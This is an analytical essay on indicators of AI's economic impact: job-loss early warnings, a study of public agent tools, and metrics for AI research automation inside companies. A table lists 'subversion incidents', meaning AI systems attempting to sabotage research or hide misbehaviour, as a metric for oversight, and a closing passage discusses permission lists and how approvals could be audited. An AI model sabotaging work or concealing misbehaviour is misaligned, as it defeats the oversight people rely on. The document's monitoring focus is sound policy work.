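Only 3 of the 11 alarms (27%) are real, because the 10% false-alarm rate applies to 76 quiet cases while the 75% detection rate applies to only 4 shocks. The alarm is still informative, since the chance of a shock in any given sector-quarter is 5% before an alarm and 27% after one.

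A stricter alarm doesn't help much. If the ministry waits for bigger jumps, the false-alarm rate might halve to 5% and the detection rate might drop to 50%. It would then get 2 real alarms and about 4 false ones, so a third of its alarms would be real, but it would miss half of the shocks.

Whether it is worth acting on every alarm depends on the cost of the response. Suppose an indicator raises 11 alarms, three of them real, and a retraining programme costs $30 million per sector and saves $90 million if the shock is real. Running the programme after every alarm costs $330 million and saves $270 million, so the ministry loses money. It could instead respond to each alarm with a $1 million study of employers' hiring plans. If the studies confirm 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirm 20% of the false ones, the ministry runs about four programmes, spends about $140 million including the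 studies, and saves about $240 million. But a study that takes three months uses up half of a six-month lead time.

Governments can adopt some policies without an accurate early warning. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about how fast AI will displace workers does not justify delaying help. This argument is most convincing for help that costs little if the displacement doesn't happen. Higher unemployment benefits go only to people who lose their jobs, so raising them after a false alarm costs almost nothing, while a retraining centre costs the same whether or not anyone needs it.

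The ministry also can't estimate an indicator's detection rate very precisely. If an indicator has caught 3 of 4 past shocks, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

### Does a surge in AI use come before job losses?

Brookings suggests that a surge of AI use in legal services may foreshadow a change in the demand for lawyers, which could be a rise or a fall. Demand could rise if cheaper legal work brought in clients who couldn't afford a lawyer before. For surges to warn of job losses, they would have to come months before falls in hiring and lead to less hiring more often than to more. Sectors without a surge would also have to avoid the same falls, since otherwise something else, such as interest rates, is the likelier cause.

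The best-known recent evidence is *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining. It estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–19 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

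The timing casts doubt on the idea that AI use gives advance warning. White-collar jobs were already declining in 2023, but only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that September that they used AI. The bureau's question missed some office uses, but AI still seems unlikely to have changed much office work by then. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also notes that the decline began long before AI advances threatened wider job losses. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap.

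AI could have affected hiring before firms used it much. An employer who expects AI to do junior work next year may leave a post empty this year. In that case, hiring falls before use rises, and an index of use would give its warning too late.

The size of the gap depends on the baseline. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, extends the 2015–19 growth rate of 1.9% a year and finds about 3 million missing jobs, twice as many as the institute's later report. Part of the difference comes from which jobs count as white-collar. Levanon's gap is about 8% of the expected total, which implies roughly 34 or 35 million actual jobs, compared with 31.9 million in the later report. A ministry that defined a shock as "5% below trend" would find one using Levanon's figures but not the report's, where the gap is 4.5%.

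The report's figures on entry-level jobs fit the Brookings claim better. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This comparison accounts for causes that affect every industry equally, but not for the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which was probably larger in technology and finance than elsewhere and raises the report's baseline average. The drop is also small. If 20% of an industry's postings were entry-level on average, the share is now between 18.4% and 19.4%, a change that normal variation in a quarterly indicator could easily hide.

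The sponsors have an interest in the answer. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), RAISE US started with more than $500 million, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. RAISE US exists to help workers displaced by AI, so it has a reason to find them. The report's caution about other causes suggests that this interest didn't decide its conclusions.

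Newer data point the other way. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that American employers had 214,000 more job openings in October 2026 than in September. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields that look most exposed to AI. These gains exceed the total increase, so openings in the rest of the economy fell. An early warning based on heavy AI use in finance would have looked like a false alarm that month. But the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, and one month of openings is weak evidence.

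The jobs may also be changing in ways that counts of openings don't capture. The consultancy PwC analyzed more than 1 billion job postings and concluded that AI is turning entry-level jobs into jobs that entry-level workers can't get, rather than eliminating them (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees clear signs of disruption in the occupations most exposed to AI, although the wider economy shows little.

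Academic studies have also reached different conclusions. Goldschlag reviews several that use the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of American households. One, which Goldschlag co-wrote, found little difference in employment between workers more and less exposed to AI. Another found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours among the more exposed. A third found no significant change in how workers are distributed across occupations. The survey has no question about AI, so researchers use estimates of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do. An occupation can be highly exposed while nobody in it uses AI, so these studies can't show whether a surge in use came before a fall in hiring. Exposed jobs are also often ones people can do from home, and two of the researchers Goldschlag cites suggest remote work explains the employment changes.

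The evidence so far neither supports nor rules out treating a surge in AI use as an early warning of job losses. Testing the claim properly would take a longer record. The Census Bureau kept the same AI question from September 2023 to October 2025, which gives eight full quarters, and the next wording lasted only eleven months. Twenty sectors over those eight quarters would supply 160 sector-quarters, twice as many as in the invented example, but all the sectors went through the same rise in interest rates and the same end to the pandemic hiring boom. In the meantime, a ministry would do better to track the hiring of junior staff directly, since the layoff rate has stayed near 1% and would have given no warning.

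### 177,436 tools for agents

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tried a different kind of indicator in a project with the Bank of England, one that tracks what AI agents are able to do. An agent can act on the outside world only through its tools, which are functions it can call to search a database, edit a file or send a payment. Many developers publish these tools for anyone to use.

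Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers. Stein found 73,338 candidates on GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

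The same model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Experts who labelled samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time. The model also matched each tool to a work task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, so that Stein could estimate the stakes of the kind of job it supports.

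Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, two sites where programmers get software packages. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, puts the starting figure at 24%. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

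Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes jobs, such as administering computer systems. Finance was the exception, with more action tools than expected for such high-stakes work. In medicine, tools processed images but didn't authorise prescriptions.

The number of servers that can make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of them are for cryptocurrency, where transfers are often hard to reverse. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to 177,436. Servers and tools are different units, so the comparison is rough, but payments don't seem to have taken a growing share of what developers build for agents. The increase in absolute numbers still matters to a central bank, which is concerned with how many agents can move money.

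The sources of the data are biased in several ways:

- Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures.
- A download is an installation, and an agent may then use the tool once, a thousand times or never. Ready-made connectors inside chatbots, and servers that run remotely, mostly don't appear.
- Programmers are over-represented. IT tools made up 90% of downloads on NPM and PyPI but 80% of recorded uses on Smithery.
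- About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, a fifth from Western Europe and 5% from China. PyPI's users are mostly Western, so China's true share is probably higher.
- Companies' private tools are missing altogether.

The 65% figure is also based on downloads. Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server offers one tool for reading files and three for editing them, each download adds one perception tool and three action tools to the totals, even if the agent only reads files. The study is good evidence that developers are choosing servers that let agents act, but not that 65% of what agents do is action.

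### What agents do, and how much

A change in how AI is used may give earlier warning than a change in how much it is used. Suppose the insurer's agents read each claim and draft a decision, and a clerk releases the payment. The insurer then lets the agents release payments under $500 themselves. The number of users stays at 300, and tokens and revenue hardly move. The only clear change is one new entry in the agents' list of tools. A government that tracked such changes would know that clerks were about to lose part of their work, and that a software error could now send money out, before either showed up in any other count.

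Stein gives an example of lead time. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Anyone following the public servers would have had four to eight months' notice that chatbots would start handling people's appointments.

However, one success doesn't establish a detection rate, and nobody has counted the public tools that never reached a wider market. There are probably a great many, because AI has made tools easy to write. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein's system has 400 mid-level task categories, so a regulator that watched them all with a 10% false-alarm rate would get about 40 false alarms each quarter.

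The study also can't show that the kind of use changed before the volume did, because both were changing at the same time. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million in just over a year. Stein doesn't measure harm or job losses either, so there is no later event to show how early the warning came.

Another objection is that harm usually requires volume. Agents that can make payments don't threaten financial stability if they move a few thousand pounds a day, but the number of payment servers could be the same if they moved a tenth of all transfers. A bank regulator would want to know the share of transactions that agents make, which Stein suggests as a follow-up.

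The classification will also become less useful over time. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use, but an agent with a web browser can read the news, file a tax return or empty a bank account, and all three appear in the data as a browser download. Stein acknowledges that tracking tools will reveal less about particular industries if general-purpose tools keep spreading. Agents that write their own tools as needed would leave no downloads to count. Stein proposes instead tracking published "skills" (instructions for carrying out a specific task with general tools) and sorting actions by how reversible or consequential they are.

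These objections limit what a regulator should do with the signal. Stein recommends tool monitoring for early, exploratory questions, followed by surveys, interviews and usage data. A jump in payment tools is a good reason for the Bank of England to ask banks how many of their transfers come from agents, but not a good reason to restrict agents.

### Use inside AI companies

Public tools leave out what AI companies do with their own models. So do user numbers and revenue, as the Navier–Stokes project showed. This internal use could matter more than its size suggests. If AI speeds up AI research, everything else a government tracks may start to change faster, including the hiring figures and the tools.

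*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for following how far AI has taken over AI research and what that does to progress and human oversight. Six of them bear most directly on the extent and kind of internal use:

| Metric | What the company would record | Who else could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Division of compute | Computing used for training, experiments, the company's own agents and customers | Governments, in confidence; outside researchers could estimate it |
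| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | Governments, in confidence |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a large training run | Governments, in confidence |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Governments, in confidence |
| Headcount | The number and seniority of researchers | Outside researchers, from public sources |
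| Permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take without a person's approval | Nobody else at first |

The division of compute is the most useful of these for measuring spread, because it puts internal and customer use in the same unit. Suppose a developer's computing changes like this in a year:

| Use | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 50 | 90 |
| Customers | 45 | 80 |
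| The company's own agents | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The company's own agents use 30 units, up from 5, whereas they would use 10 if the company had simply doubled in size. Customer use grew only 1.8-fold, so internal use rose from 11% of customer use to 38%. The company's revenue would reflect only the growth in customer use.

Companies already track their computing closely, because they have to reserve chips for training months in advance and control costs, but they lack a common set of categories. If a company's agent launches an experiment on 1,000 chips, one developer might record the computing as an experiment and another as internal agent use, so their figures wouldn't be comparable. Greater efficiency also lowers the figure for the same work, as with any count of compute. A slump in sales would raise the ratio of internal to customer use even if research didn't change.

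The capital share is easier to calculate. A developer that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. The share should rise as AI does more of the work that researchers used to do. But it also rises when the company plans a bigger training run or when chips get more expensive, so it means little without figures on how the developer divides its compute.

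Companies have good reason to keep these figures private, because the division of compute would show competitors how much a rival has and how it is being used. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests that governments build systems for confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. With only a handful of large developers, even a total reveals a lot. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure to find the sum of the other two.

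Some companies have disclosed relevant figures. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Anthropic surveyed its staff on whether its Claude Opus 4.5 model could do all the work of a junior researcher, and published the results with the model. OpenAI gave the number of agents and output tokens behind its Navier–Stokes proof. These figures use different units, so they can't be used to compare the companies. The share of code written by AI also can't rise above 100%, a limit it has in common with the share of firms that report using AI in surveys.

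Outside estimates of compute are less detailed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about half its 2025 compute on research and training, but doesn't separate the compute used by the company's own agents from the compute used to train models. Many leading developers stopped publishing their training compute in 2024, although the EU AI Act now requires some disclosure.

The researchers acknowledge that many of these metrics record automation that has already happened. Tests of whether AI can do research tasks give earlier warning, but they are poor predictors of how much AI will speed up real research.

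The last stage of automation could also be hard to see coming. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for people to choose the direction and five for everything else. If AI does everything else 100 times faster, the project takes just over five days, about half as long. If AI then learns to choose the direction as quickly, the project takes about two and a half hours. Most of the metrics would barely change, because by their measure AI was already doing nearly all the tasks.

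Permission lists, which record what a company lets its AI systems do without approval, could give more notice than the other internal metrics, because a company has to let a system launch large training runs on its own before the system can do so. The lists take little work to compile, because companies that run agents already have to set access rights. Actual practice may be looser than the list if staff approve requests without reading them or grant exceptions freely. A company that fears regulation could also understate what it allows. An outside auditor could check the list by sampling training runs and looking up in the logs whether a person or an AI system approved each one.
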